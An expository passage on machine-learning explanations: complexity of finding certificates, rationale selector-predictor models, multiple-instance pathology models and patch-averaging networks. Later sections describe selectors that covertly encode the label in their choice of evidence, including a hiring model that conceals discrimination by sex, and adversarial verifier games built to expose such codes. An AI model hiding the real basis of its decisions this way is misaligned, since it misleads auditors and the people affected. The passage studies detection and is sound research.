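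To find the explanations, Shih and colleagues first convert the classifier into a decision diagram, a kind of flowchart that tests the features in a fixed order. After this conversion, finding the explanations of one decision in the voting data took about 0.02 seconds. They prove that the conversion is NP-hard, even for naive Bayes, the simple type of classifier used in both examples. NP-hard means that no known method solves every case in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. The theorem does not settle how hard it is to find the smallest explanation.

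In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) study classifiers with yes-or-no inputs. Given a classifier, an input and a number k, they ask how hard it is to decide whether the classifier's answer has a certificate of at most k values. They also ask how hard it is to check a proposed certificate.

| Classifier | Check a proposed certificate | Decide whether one of size k or less exists |
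|---|---|---|
| Perceptron | Polynomial time | Polynomial time |
| Decision tree | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Multilayer perceptron | coNP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

A perceptron adds up weighted inputs and compares the total with a threshold. We can find its smallest certificate by ranking the inputs by how strongly each supports the answer, then taking them in order until no values of the remaining inputs could change the answer. The admissions classifier can be written as a perceptron in which good grades and work experience have the most weight. Good grades alone are not enough, because the classifier's probability of admission is only 0.04 if everything else is unfavourable. Adding work experience raises it to 0.91, above the threshold of 0.50, so these two facts form the smallest certificate.

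A multilayer perceptron is a basic neural network made of layers of such units, each layer feeding into the next. A proposed certificate fails if even one way of filling in the hidden values changes the network's answer. Confirming a certificate therefore means ruling out every such way, and 100 hidden yes-or-no values can be filled in about 10³⁰ ways. This is why the entry is coNP-complete. Finding a small certificate also requires searching over the possible sets, which raises the problem to the still harder class Σ₂ᵖ. Barceló and colleagues note that the results hold even for networks with only a few layers.

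Wäldchen and colleagues prove that accepting 99% instead of certainty does not, in general, make the search easier. For Boolean circuits, which a neural network can imitate, deciding whether a δ-relevant set of at most k values exists is NP^PP-complete for any fixed δ with 1/2 ≤ δ < 1. A problem in the class NP^PP can combine a search over sets with a count of the completions that keep the answer. *Efficient Explanations With Relevant Sets* (2021) shows that the problem is easier for decision trees, where it falls within NP.

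Sampling makes it easier to check a given set, but a program must still search over sets. With about 880 random completions, a program can be right at least two thirds of the time when distinguishing a set that preserves the answer with probability at least 0.95 from one that does so with probability below 0.90. More completions reduce the error. A program can always return the whole input, which for an input of d values is at most d times the smallest possible size. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that no polynomial-time method can guarantee a result within a factor of d^(1−α) of the smallest size, for any fixed α between 0 and 1, unless P = NP. P = NP would mean that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve.

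These worst-case results rule out a fast method that works for every classifier and every input, but a particular classifier may be much easier, as both papers acknowledge. Wäldchen and colleagues report that in a companion paper, their approximate method found small relevant sets for several image classification tasks, although it can't guarantee that they are the smallest. A patch highlighted by such a method may be sufficient for the model even if a smaller or quite different patch would be too.

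### What a certificate cannot show about a model

A proof that a label has a small certificate shows that the evidence is in the input, but not that a trained classifier uses it. A classifier might instead rely on a dot of ink that technicians put on suspicious slides, much as the skin-clinic classifier could rely on the ruler.

Analysing the classifier's own function does not fully solve this. Two programs could both return "tumour" if a slide contains either tumour cells or ink. One checks for ink first and stops if it finds any, while the other checks for tumour cells first. The programs give the same answer on every slide, so they have the same certificates. On a slide with both ink and tumour cells, the certificates can't be used to tell which program checked for the cells.

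## Models built to decide from selected parts

Engineers can partly determine in advance what a classifier will use by limiting what reaches its final decision. In text, a selector can pass only a few words to the predictor. On a microscope slide, a model can score every tile and label the slide from the highest score or from a weighted average. In photographs, a network can average the evidence from small patches. A highlighted part means something different in each design.

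### Choosing words and predicting from them

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, trained two neural networks together, a selector and a predictor. The selector reads the whole text and gives each word a probability of being in the rationale. A random draw based on these probabilities then keeps or drops each word, and the predictor receives only the words that remain. The training data contain labels but no marked rationales.

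Let y be the true label, and let z be a mask with a one for each selected word. The loss, which training tries to make small, is

loss = (prediction from the selected words − y)² + λ₁ Σ zₜ + λ₂ Σ |zₜ − zₜ₋₁|

The first term is the prediction error. The λ₁ term adds a penalty for each selected word. The λ₂ term adds a penalty for each break, a place where the text switches between selected and unselected words, so it favours whole phrases. If λ₁ and λ₂ were both zero, the selector could pass on the entire text, and the pair would work like an ordinary classifier.

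In their main experiment, Lei and colleagues set λ₁, the penalty per selected word, between 0.0002 and 0.0004. They set λ₂, the penalty per break between selected and unselected words, to twice that. With λ₁ at 0.0003 and λ₂ at 0.0006, selecting ten consecutive words from the middle of a text adds a penalty of 0.0042. Selecting ten isolated words adds 0.0150, because each has a break on either side. The difference of 0.0108 is larger than the average squared error of a similar network that read the full text (0.0087), so selecting scattered words rarely reduces the error enough to offset the extra penalty.

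The yes-or-no choice makes training difficult. Networks learn through small adjustments, and there is nothing halfway between keeping a word and dropping it. Lei and colleagues therefore adjust the selector's probabilities to reduce the average loss over all possible masks. A text of 145 words, the average in their data, has about 4 × 10⁴³ masks, so they estimate the direction of the adjustment from a few random draws:

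gradient for the selector ≈ average over the draws of [loss(z) × ∇ log p(z | text)]

Here p(z | text) is the probability the selector assigns to mask z. Training moves against this gradient, which makes masks with a high loss less likely. If one mask has a loss of 0.05 and another 0.01, the first has five times as much weight in the update. The predictor learns in the usual way from the words it receives.

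A few draws give a noisy estimate. *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables* (Bastings, Aziz and Titov, 2019) replaced the draw with a number between 0 and 1 that scales each word, where 0 removes the word. This lets ordinary gradients reach the selector. On the same kind of data, this version had a lower prediction error than the sampled one.

### What the selector picked in beer reviews

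Lei and colleagues tested their model on 1.58 million beer reviews, each with ratings of up to five stars for appearance, smell, palate, taste and overall impression. The ratings for different aspects had an average correlation of 63.5%, so a predictor could guess the smell rating from a sentence about taste. To prevent this, Lei and colleagues built a separate training set of 80,000 to 90,000 reviews for each aspect, choosing reviews whose rating for that aspect was hardest to predict from the other ratings.

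In another 994 reviews, annotators had marked which aspect each sentence described. When the model predicted the appearance rating, it selected 14% of the words, and 96% of those were in sentences about appearance. It selected 7% of the words for smell and 7% for palate, and 95% and 80% of those were in sentences about the matching aspect. For appearance, smell and palate respectively, a network that ranked words by attention reached 81%, 88% and 65%, and a linear classifier using single words and word pairs reached 38%, 22% and 25%.

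Lei and colleagues call these percentages "precision", but they measure whether the words are on topic, not how often the predicted rating is right, so they are evidence that the rationales are plausible. They were also obtained with training sets that Lei and colleagues had filtered to reduce the correlation between aspects, and a hospital with a few thousand records may have too few to filter this way.

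The network's typical error was about half a star when it used the full text, and the selector and predictor came close to this with a small share of the words.

A second experiment used questions from AskUbuntu, a help forum, and the task was to find earlier questions on the same problem. Rationales with 12% of the words scored 54.6% on a standard measure of ranking quality, slightly above the 53.0% for the full body of the question. But the selector could also choose words from the title, and the title alone scored 60.0% with about 10% of the words, so a fixed rule that always picked the title would have beaten the trained selector.

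### Training the selector and predictor separately

Jain, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, avoid the noisy joint training by splitting the work into three steps:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on full texts, and use it to give every word an importance score.
2. Keep the highest-scoring words, or the highest-scoring run of consecutive words, up to a fixed length.
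3. Train a new classifier that only ever receives the words kept in step 2.

The importance scores can come from attention or gradients, and they don't have to reflect what the first classifier used. Jain and colleagues claim faithfulness only for the final classifier, which has no access to the other words. To preserve that restriction, they pass on the words themselves rather than the first network's internal representations. In a modern language model, the representation of one word can carry information from every other word in the text, so a high weight on "stomach" might partly reflect a sentence three paragraphs away.

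The table compares this method with joint training on five datasets. Each score is the average F1 (maximum 1) for the best of two or more variants.

| Dataset | Share of text kept | Full text | Joint training | Separate training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences from film reviews | 20% | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| News topics | 20% | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Abstracts of clinical trials | 10% | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
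| Full film reviews | 30% | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Questions about a passage | 20% | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.67 |

Separate training did better on every dataset except news topics, and its scores varied less between runs. On the film-review sentences, the joint model's score ranged from 0.47 to 0.84 depending on the random numbers used to start training, while the separate method stayed between 0.80 and 0.82. The comparison may be slightly unfair to the joint model, because Jain and colleagues cut its rationales to the fixed length before testing. They did this because the model often selected either the whole text or nothing.

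The trial abstracts come closest to medical records. The task is to decide what a trial found about a treatment, and the score fell from 0.73 to 0.68 when the classifier received only a tenth of the text. Jain and colleagues also trained a selector on text that people had marked. This improved the result slightly on these abstracts but did not help with the questions about a passage.

More recently, Kamp and colleagues trained four small language models to recognise which words belonged to human rationales, and found no relationship between how well the models did this and how sufficient the rationales were. A rationale can therefore be enough for a model and still be hard for a selector to find, which is another reason to be careful with marked passages. The researchers also trained a model to direct its attention to the marked words while it read the full text. This sometimes helped when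 the test texts came from a new domain, but the benefit varied by task and model. Because the model can still read the rest of the text, this approach cannot guarantee that it used only the rationale.

### One label for a slide of a thousand tiles

Pathology slides are too large for a standard image network to process at once, and marking every tumour by hand is expensive. Hospitals do, however, have a diagnosis for each slide. Campanella, Silva and Fuchs (2018), in *Terabyte-scale Deep Multiple Instance Learning for Classification and Localization in Pathology*, used such diagnoses to train a network on 12,160 prostate biopsies, of which 2,424 contained cancer. They relied on the multiple-instance assumption that a slide is positive if at least one tile is. Training repeats four steps:

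1. Cut each slide into tiles, about 1,000 with tissue at the highest magnification.
2. Run the current network on every tile to get a probability of cancer.
3. Take the tile with the highest probability on each slide.
4. Adjust the network to move that tile's probability towards 1 if the slide has cancer, and towards 0 if it does not.

At first the top tile is little better than a random pick. On a healthy slide, lowering the top tile's probability is still correct, because every tile is healthy. On a slide with cancer, the top tile may show harmless tissue, and step 4 then wrongly raises its probability. But similar tissue will also appear in the top tile on healthy slides, where the same step lowers its probability again. Tumour tissue occurs only on slides with cancer, so its probability can keep rising.

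Training would also raise the probability the network assigns to anything else that occurs only on positive slides, such as the ink dot on suspicious slides. Campanella and colleagues found inked regions among the top tiles of negative slides, so the network had at least some examples from which to learn that ink doesn't indicate a positive slide.

On 1,824 test slides, the best single network had an AUC of 0.977. AUC is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen positive slide higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Taking the highest score from networks at three magnifications raised the AUC to 0.979. According to *Unleashing the potential of digital pathology data by training computer-aided diagnosis models*, Campanella's 2019 study used over 30,000 slides of prostate, breast and skin tissue and reached an AUC of 0.986.

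The errors help show how reliable the tiles are as evidence. The best single network wrongly flagged 55 healthy slides (3.7%) and missed 33 with cancer (9.4%). These figures imply that about 318 of the 373 flagged slides had cancer, a precision of 0.85. If false alarms on different tiles were independent, a rate of 3.7% per healthy slide would mean about one false alarm in 26,000 healthy tiles.

A pathologist reviewed the model's 55 false positives and 33 missed cases. Of the false positives, seven looked highly suspicious for cancer, six were atypical enough to need further staining, and 18 showed conditions known to resemble prostate cancer. The pathologist found no cancer in six of the missed cases and very little in the others. Some of the apparent errors may therefore be errors in the recorded diagnoses, or cases where the cancer was on another slide.

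### Attention pooling

Training on one tile per slide ignores most of the data. Ilse, Tomczak and Welling (2018), in *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning*, instead combine all the patches in a weighted average and let the network learn the weights. A first network turns each patch k into a list of features, hₖ. A small second network gives each patch a weight, aₖ, and the model computes

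s = Σ aₖ hₖ, where aₖ = exp(wᵀ tanh(V hₖ)) ÷ Σⱼ exp(wᵀ tanh(V hⱼ))

A final classifier predicts the label from the summary s. Training sets the values of w and V along with the rest of the model. Dividing by the sum over all patches makes the weights add up to 1, so people often display them as a heat map of the evidence.

Suppose one patch has a score of 2 before the exponential and all the others have 0. That patch gets 71% of the weight in a bag of four patches but only about 1% in a bag of 672, where it would need a score of about 6.5 to get half. The brightest patch on a heat map may therefore contribute only a small part of the summary. The weight also doesn't show whether a patch raises or lowers the probability of disease, and the weights add up to 1 even on a healthy slide.

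Ilse and colleagues tested the method on small image crops, not whole slides. One dataset had 58 breast images, each cut into 672 patches and labelled "malignant" if it contained cancer cells. The better of two attention versions reached 75.5% accuracy and an AUC of 0.799. Giving every patch the same weight did almost as well (74.1% and 0.796), so the learned weights added little on this dataset.

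Attention helped more on 100 colon images, with an accuracy of 90.4% against 86.0% for the plain average. The label was whether an image contained epithelial cells, the type from which colon cancer develops, rather than whether it showed cancer. Ilse and colleagues show example heat maps in which the bright patches largely match the epithelial cells that experts marked, but they do not score the agreement across all images.

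Attention pooling is now a standard part of slide-level models. The survey *Artificial Intelligence for Colorectal Cancer Diagnosis* describes it as the way these models turn patch features into a prediction for the whole slide, and says it finds the most diagnostically relevant tissue. Researchers are still revising the mechanism, for example in *Normal Guidance is what Attention Needs* (2026).

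Sharma, Liu and Rantalainen (2025), in *A method for spatial interpretation of weakly supervised deep learning models*, note that researchers also train slide-level models to predict survival or response to treatment. A single tile may never justify these labels. A patient's survival depends on age, treatment and the extent of the disease, so an expert can't mark a tile that makes "died within five years" true.

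### Learning from the absence of a healthy sign

Under the multiple-instance assumption, a slide is positive because of something it contains. *Reproducibility in Multiple Instance Learning* (Raff and Holt, 2023) tested whether popular models follow this assumption by training them on artificial bags of items. Every positive bag contained at least one item of a positive type, and every negative bag contained a conspicuous harmless item that never occurred in the positive bags. A model could therefore fit the training data equally well by learning "positive if a positive item is present" or "positive if the harmless item is absent".

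This would be like a laboratory putting a blue sticker on every healthy slide, so that a classifier could report cancer whenever the sticker was missing. To find out which rule each model had learned, Raff and Holt moved the harmless item to the positive bags in the test data. This should not affect a model that looks for positive items.

The models were trained on 100,000 bags. The pooling layer of Ilse and colleagues had an AUC of 1.000 on the training bags and 0.000 on the test bags, where it ranked every positive bag below every negative one. Three other widely used designs had the same result. A fifth, based on Hopfield networks, failed to learn even the training data. Two models passed with a test AUC of 1.000: mi-Net, an older design that takes the highest score of any item, and CausalMIL, which infers a label for each item.

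Taking the maximum passes if each tile is scored independently, because adding a harmless tile can then never lower the highest score. The absence of a harmless tile therefore can't cause the model to label a slide positive. A weighted average can fail because the final classifier receives a mixture of all the tiles and can learn to treat a healthy feature as evidence against disease. Raff and Holt did not test the model of Campanella and colleagues, but the same argument applies to it because it also labels a slide by its highest-scoring tile.

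Taking the maximum can fail when a label depends on two parts together. Raff and Holt also built bags that are positive only if they contain two different types of item, much as the label "disease in both lungs" requires disease in each lung. On one such test, mi-Net had an AUC of 0.000, while the attention pooling layer reached 1.000. In another test, the negative bags had one or two copies of a single type during training, but 35 to 40 copies at test time. The attention pooling layer's AUC then fell to 0.477, slightly worse than chance.

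These results show what a design can learn when one sign in the data perfectly predicts the label. They don't show that any particular pathology model has learned to look for missing healthy tissue, and real slides seldom have a sign as reliable as the sticker. Passing is also weak evidence that a method follows the multiple-instance assumption, since one older method passed the first test with an AUC of 0.998 although its designers had deliberately ignored that assumption. Still, a heat map from attention pooling cannot rule out that the label depends on something missing from the slide, because no highlighted patch could show that.

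### Averaging the evidence from small patches

In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, Brendel and Bethge (2019) built image classifiers that can use only small patches. They modified a standard network so that each of its final features depends on a square of 9, 17 or 33 pixels a side. The resulting networks, called BagNets, give each patch a score for every class, average the scores over all patches regardless of position, and convert the averages into probabilities.

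They trained the networks on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and counted an answer as correct if the true class was among the network's five most probable. On images 224 pixels wide, the results were:

| Patch width | Share of the image in one patch | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 17 pixels | 0.6% | 80.5% |
| 33 pixels | 2.2% | 87.6% |

The 17-pixel network matched the accuracy of AlexNet, an earlier network that uses the whole image. A network can therefore classify many photographs without information about how their parts fit together. In Brendel and Bethge's example, a picture of five separate wheels would give a BagNet more evidence for "bicycle" than a picture of a bicycle.

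The accuracy of 87.6% comes from averaging the scores of all the patches, and no single patch has to be enough to justify the label. Suppose a network distinguishes cats, dogs and cars. One patch shows fur and gives scores of 5 for cat, 5 for dog and 0 for car. Another shows a shape that fits a cat or a car and gives 5, 0 and 5. From either patch alone, the probability of "cat" is about 50%. The average scores are 5, 2.5 and 2.5, which raise the probability to 86% because the first patch rules out "car" and the second rules out "dog".

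Averaging patch scores can also give the wrong label when a single patch should decide it. Suppose a tumour patch has a score of +8 for "tumour" over "healthy", and a normal patch −2. The tumour patch alone gives "tumour" a probability above 99.9%. On a slide with one tumour patch and 999 normal ones, the average score is −1.99 and the probability is 12%. To reach 50%, 200 of the 1,000 patches would have to contain tumour. Averaging therefore suits diffuse disease better than a search for one small tumour.

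Because a BagNet simply averages the evidence from its patches, it shows exactly how much each patch contributed. The patches with the strongest evidence for "tench", a large fish, often showed fingers against a green background, since people hold the fish up for the camera. Typewriter keys also counted as evidence for a handheld computer. These patches were strong evidence for the network but would not justify the label to a person.

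Ordinary networks may work somewhat similarly. Brendel and Bethge scrambled images in a way that kept local textures but not overall shapes. The accuracy of VGG-16, a standard network, fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, although people found many of the scrambled images hard to recognise. Deeper networks showed more interaction between distant parts of an image, so their decisions are less like a sum over patches.

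### What each design guarantees

| Design | What the final label depends on | What the highlighted part guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Selector and predictor | The selected words | The predictor used no other words |
| Highest-scoring tile | One tile for a positive label, every tile for a negative | For a positive label, the tile alone gives the same score |
| Attention pooling | Every patch, with unequal weights | How much weight the patch had in the summary |
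| Patch averaging | Every patch, with equal weights | How much the patch added to each class's score |

If the model labels a slide positive, the highest-scoring tile alone guarantees that label. Its sufficiency drop is exactly zero, and no change to the other tiles could make the model label the slide negative. The tile does not guarantee that the model's label is correct, and it gives no comparable guarantee for a negative label.

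In a model with a selector and a predictor, only the predictor is guaranteed to use nothing but the rationale, because the selector reads the whole text to choose it. If someone runs the rationale alone through both parts, the selector may choose fewer words, and the label may change.

### What a high score leaves open

When a model scores nearly as well from rationales as from full texts, the rationales must contain most of the information the full-text model was using, but this doesn't show that the selector chose well. Jain and colleagues showed people rationales from 100 film reviews and asked whether each review was positive or negative. People were right 92% of the time with the best rationales from separate training, and 84% of the time with a random passage of the same length. The verdict appears so often in film reviews that almost any long passage contains it.

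Questions about a passage are a harder test, because the answer may depend on one or two sentences. Readers judged 87% of the answers correctly when they saw rationales that people had marked, 69% with the best rationales from separate training, and 65% with random passages. Yet the classifier scored almost the same on the rationale (0.67) as on the full text (0.68). The full-text classifier probably made little use of the decisive sentences either, so it lost little when the selector left them out.

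Jain and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't explain why the selector chose a particular passage or how the predictor used it. Zheng, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models*, consider the unexplained choice a serious flaw, because a flexible selector could predict the label itself and encode it in the words it selects.

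## How a selector can signal the label, and how an adversary can expose it

Suppose half the photographs in a collection show a boat and half show an island, and every photograph contains both sea and sky. A selector and a predictor that train together could learn a code in which the selector passes on a patch of sea for every boat and a patch of sky for every island. The predictor would then always be right. But half the photographs that contain sea show an island, so a patch of sea has a precision of only 0.5 for the label "boat".

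Wäldchen and colleagues use a photograph of a boat at sea to illustrate encoding by selection, where the selector conveys the label by which parts it picks rather than by what those parts show. The selector reads the whole photograph, so it can recognise the boat and then pick a patch of sea to signal "boat". Someone who sees the sea highlighted learns nothing about why the model answered "boat".

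The code can arise without anyone programming it, because joint training rewards accurate labels and short rationales, and a code provides both. Even a small selection can signal the label. A selector that shows one pixel of a 28-by-28 image has 784 positions to choose from, and ten are enough to signal which digit it is. Choosing which 14 words to show from a 579-word report can carry about 92 bits of information, while a yes-or-no label needs one bit.

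*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) proves that a code of this kind is the best solution to the training problem when the input fully determines the label, there are at least as many input features as labels, and training penalises every additional feature the selector picks. The best selector then never picks more than one feature. Actual training may not reach this optimum, so the theorem does not show how often real models learn such a code.

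### Evidence that trained models use codes

The clearest evidence that a selector can signal the label comes from an experiment by Jethani and colleagues with L2X, an existing method that trains a selector and a predictor together. They trained it on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and let the selector show the predictor one pixel per image. The predictor identified 96.0% of the digits correctly. A single pixel's brightness can't distinguish ten digits that well, so the predictor must have been inferring the label from the pixel's position.

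In *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019) found text rationales that look like the start of a code for the label. One beer review complains of a cloudy, washed-out beer "like swamp water", with no head and no lacing. The model of Lei and colleagues selected "really cloudy lots", "yellow", "no" and "no". A second model, whose selector also received a predicted label, selected ". looks", "no" and "no". Yu and colleagues warn that such a selector could learn to highlight a full stop for positive reviews and a comma for negative ones. The words selected from the beer review are only suggestive of a code, because "no" is also part of the real evidence that the beer lacked head and lacing.

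Zheng, Booth and colleagues built a selector by hand to show that the words it selects can encode the label. The selector first classifies the whole sentence, then shows the first word if the verdict is positive and the first two if it is negative. A less obvious version shows the three most positive or three most negative words, depending on the verdict. These rationales would look sensible to a reader, although a black-box classifier had already made the decision.

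Zheng and colleagues also measured how stable rationales are in two trained models, using film-review sentences with five grades of sentiment. They replaced one word in a sentence with a synonym and kept only the cases where the model's label stayed the same. The rationale changed in 33.5% of cases for the more accurate model and 22.6% for the other. In the more accurate model, over 70% of the changes involved words other than the replaced one. Graduate students who knew machine learning then tried to match rationales to the original and altered sentences. They matched 45 of 80 pairs correctly, and guessing would get about 40.

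We would expect unstable rationales if the selector's choice of words carried a hidden message, but a noisy selector would produce them too. These results therefore show that people could not predict what the selector would pick, but not that it was using a code.

A selector can also leave out evidence that determines how to read the rest. Jethani and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts deaths among patients with chest pain. If troponin, a blood marker of heart injury, is abnormal, heart imaging is the best guide to the outcome, and if it is normal, a chest X-ray may be better. The selector can use the troponin value to choose which scan to show, and show nothing else. The predictor can then infer the troponin result from the scan it receives, so the rationale omits the blood test even though it mattered for every patient.

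### Checking a rationale with a second predictor

One way to detect a code is to give the rationale to a predictor that never learned it. Jethani and colleagues propose EVAL-X, a predictor trained on randomly masked inputs, where each feature is kept or hidden with equal probability. Because the masks are independent of the label, EVAL-X can learn only from the unmasked values. Given a patch of sea, it should return "boat" with 50% probability. Retraining an ordinary predictor on the selector's rationales would be an unreliable check, because that predictor could also learn the code.

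EVAL-X may be less reliable for very small rationales. In an image of 784 pixels, a random mask of this kind nearly always keeps between 350 and 435 pixels, so the predictor is almost never trained on inputs that show only a single pixel.

Jain and colleagues train their selector separately from the predictor. Because nothing adjusts the selector to suit the predictor, training doesn't push it to encode the label in its choice of words, though that choice could still reveal the label by accident.

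Yu and colleagues instead add a network that predicts the label from the complement. They reward the selector when the ordinary predictor succeeds and this complement predictor fails. In the boat example, the boat is still in the complement, so the complement predictor succeeds and the selector loses its reward. To keep the reward, the selector has to put the boat in the rationale.

Zheng and colleagues point out that the selector can still signal the label by including all the real evidence and adding the first word or two as a cue. The predictor can then read only the cue. Hiding all the evidence from the complement predictor also makes rationales longer when a record repeats itself. In a pathology report, for example, the selector has to include every mention of the stomach.

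Researchers were still working on this problem in 2025. *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* (2025) lists several later remedies, including one in which the selector and the predictor share a text encoder, and proposes another for models built on pre-trained language models.

### Adding a dishonest selector

Wäldchen and colleagues use a second selector that tries to mislead the predictor. They name the players after the Merlin-Arthur protocol in complexity theory, where a powerful prover tries to convince a limited verifier. Each round has three steps:

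1. The honest selector, Merlin, sends a part of the input that should lead the predictor to the true label.
2. The dishonest selector, Morgana, sends a part of the same input that should lead the predictor to a false label. She can choose any part but cannot alter it.
3. The predictor, Arthur, sees one part at a time without knowing who sent it. He answers with a label or with "don't know".

The code for boats and islands now fails. When the photograph shows an island, the dishonest selector sends a patch of sea, and the predictor wrongly answers "boat". The predictor can avoid this mistake by answering "don't know" to both sea and sky, but then the honest selector can no longer use them to get the right label. It has to send something that appears in only one kind of photograph, such as a mast or a palm tree.

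"Don't know" is necessary because some parts are ambiguous. Without it, the predictor would have to answer "boat" or "island" when given a patch of sea, and the dishonest selector could exploit either answer.

During training, the predictor minimises

loss = (1 − γ) × [−log p(true label | honest part)] + γ × [−log p(true label or "don't know" | dishonest part)]

Here γ is the weight the loss gives to the predictor being misled. Suppose the honest selector sends a patch of sea from boat photographs as often as the dishonest one sends it from island photographs. The loss is lowest when the predictor gives "boat" a probability of 1 − γ and "don't know" a probability of γ. With γ at 0.67, "don't know" is the more likely answer. With γ below 0.5, "boat" would be more likely, and the honest selector could still use sea as a code for "boat". Wäldchen and colleagues set γ above 0.5 in their experiments.

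### A lower bound on precision

The game gives two error rates that anyone can measure on test data. The completeness error, ε_c, is the share of inputs for which the honest selector fails to get the true label. The soundness error, ε_s, is the share for which the dishonest selector gets a false label. Both are taken from whichever class has the worse rate. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that the average precision of the honest selector's rationales is at least

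1 − ε_c − (κ ε_s ÷ α) ÷ (1 − ε_c + κ ε_s ÷ (αB))

The other three quantities are:

- **Class imbalance, B**, is the size of the larger class divided by the size of the smaller. It is 1 when the classes are equal.
- **Relative success rate, α**, compares the skill of the two selectors. It considers only inputs that contain a part the honest selector could use to get a particular label. It then divides the dishonest selector's success at getting that label when it is false by the honest selector's success when it is true. A value of 0.5 means that the dishonest selector succeeds half as often.
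- **Asymmetric feature correlation, κ**, measures how far a set of features can be crowded into a few inputs of one class while being spread over many inputs of the other.

If both errors are 0.05 and the other quantities are 1, the bound is 0.95 − 0.05 ÷ 1.00 = 0.90. With κ at 6, it is 0.95 − 0.30 ÷ 1.25 = 0.71. Here are some other values with the same two errors:

| κ | α | B | Average precision is at least |
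|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.85 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 6 | 1 | 9 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1 | 1 | 0.49 |

An imbalance of 9 corresponds to 100 slides with tumour in a set of 1,000. By the last row, the guarantee is no better than a coin toss, although the predictor still has an error rate of only 5% with either selector.

The bound applies to the average precision, so individual rationales can fall below it. An average of 0.90 guarantees only that at least half of the inputs have a rationale with a precision of 0.80 or more. With an average of 0.99, at least 90% of inputs have one with a precision of 0.90 or more.

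### Fish and fruit

Wäldchen and colleagues show why κ has to be in the formula with an invented collection of 14 pictures. It uses six different fish and six different fruits:

| Class | Single-item pictures | Crowded picture |
|---|---|---|
| A | Six, each with a different fish | One with all six fruits |
| B | Six, each with a different fruit | One with all six fish |

The honest selector can show a fish for class A and a fruit for class B. This gives the right label for 12 of the 14 pictures and fails only for the two crowded ones. The dishonest selector can mislead the predictor only on those two, because the other pictures contain nothing else to show. Both error rates are therefore 1/7.

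Yet no rationale in this game is informative. Each fish and each fruit appears in exactly one picture of class A and one of class B, so its precision is 0.5. If we ignored κ by setting it to 1, the formula would give a lower bound of 0.71, which is too high. In this game κ is 6, which lowers the bound to 0.36, below the actual precision. Wäldchen and colleagues note that the complement predictor of Yu and colleagues has the same weakness.

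For real images, nobody knows how to calculate κ. It can't exceed the number of different features in one input, but that limit is rarely helpful. An image 28 pixels wide and high contains 625 squares of 4 × 4 pixels. If κ were as high as 625 and the completeness error were 0.05, a guarantee of 0.90 would require the dishonest selector to succeed on no more than one image in 12,500. Wäldchen and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that the honest selector would struggle to find features with a high κ even when a dataset contains them.

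The value of α depends on how well someone searches for misleading parts. Wäldchen and colleagues suggest that an auditor could test a company's hiring model with the auditor's own dishonest selector. If that selector were much weaker than the company's honest one, a low soundness error would mean little. When each record contains few facts, the auditor can try every selection, because there are only 3,432 ways to choose seven facts from a record of 14.

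### Hiding the real reason in a hiring decision

Wäldchen and colleagues tested whether the game stops a model from hiding what its decisions are based on. They used census records that listed each person's sex, education, working hours and other facts, and trained a model to accept only men. The honest selector could show one fact per person, and they penalised it for showing "sex".

When training did not account for the dishonest selector, the selector and predictor learned a code. The selector showed "education" for men and "hours per week" for women, so the model could discriminate without ever showing "sex". A dishonest selector could have fooled this predictor by swapping the two features.

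Wäldchen and colleagues then required the predictor to resist the dishonest selector at least 90% of the time. With the same penalty, the honest selector went back to showing "sex", which made the discrimination visible. With a higher penalty, it hid "sex" again, but accuracy fell to 45%, about what guessing would give, so the model could no longer discriminate while hiding the reason.

This result depended on removing "marital status" and "relationship" from the records, since both are closely related to sex. With those columns present, the selector could show one of them instead and would need no code, because the value "husband" is itself strong evidence that someone is a man.

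### Testing the bound on digits

To compare the bound with measured precision, Wäldchen and colleagues trained models to distinguish 2 from 4 and 6 from 9. They estimated the precision of a rationale by finding every image with the same values at the rationale's pixels. One rationale for a 4 appeared in 13 images, all fours, and one for a 2 appeared in 16 images, all twos.

The measured precision was always above the bound. The bound was close to the measured value for large rationales but far below it for very small ones. Part of the reason is that when the rationales had few pixels, the predictor tended to output "don't know" for one of the digits. Suppose it recognises 99% of the fours but only 10% of the twos. The completeness error is the error rate on the worse class, which is 0.90. Even with a soundness error of 0.01 and every other quantity at 1, the bound is about 0.01, however informative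 the rationales are.

The bound was also too pessimistic when the honest selector was a trained network and the dishonest one searched each test image directly, because the two selectors differed in skill. For digits, these tests support the assumption that κ is small and α is not far below 1. They provide little evidence about tissue slides, where exact patches almost never recur.

### Attacking a predictor after training

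High accuracy during training doesn't rule out a code between the selector and the predictor, even with an adversary present, because the predictor may have learned to recognise patterns specific to that adversary. In *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) therefore freeze the predictor after training and optimise a new attack against it.

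The game has one selector, the prover, which always argues for "yes", whether or not that is correct. The predictor, or verifier, tries to give the true answer. So the two cooperate when the true answer is yes and compete when it is no.

Anil and colleagues show that the order in which the players choose their strategies matters. If the prover chooses first, the verifier can adapt to the prover's messages, so the prover does best by sending messages that contain no information. If the verifier chooses first, before it knows the input, the only stable outcome is a verifier that accepts good evidence and cannot be fooled. If both choose at once, that outcome is still stable, but so is one in which the verifier ignores the prover.

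Anil and colleagues tested the game on images of 10 × 10 squares in two colours, each containing a small plus sign whose colour determined whether the label was "yes" or "no". The verifier could look at only part of the image, so it relied on the prover to tell it where to look. After training, they froze the verifier and tried to deceive it, first by optimising a new prover and then by optimising the messages directly.

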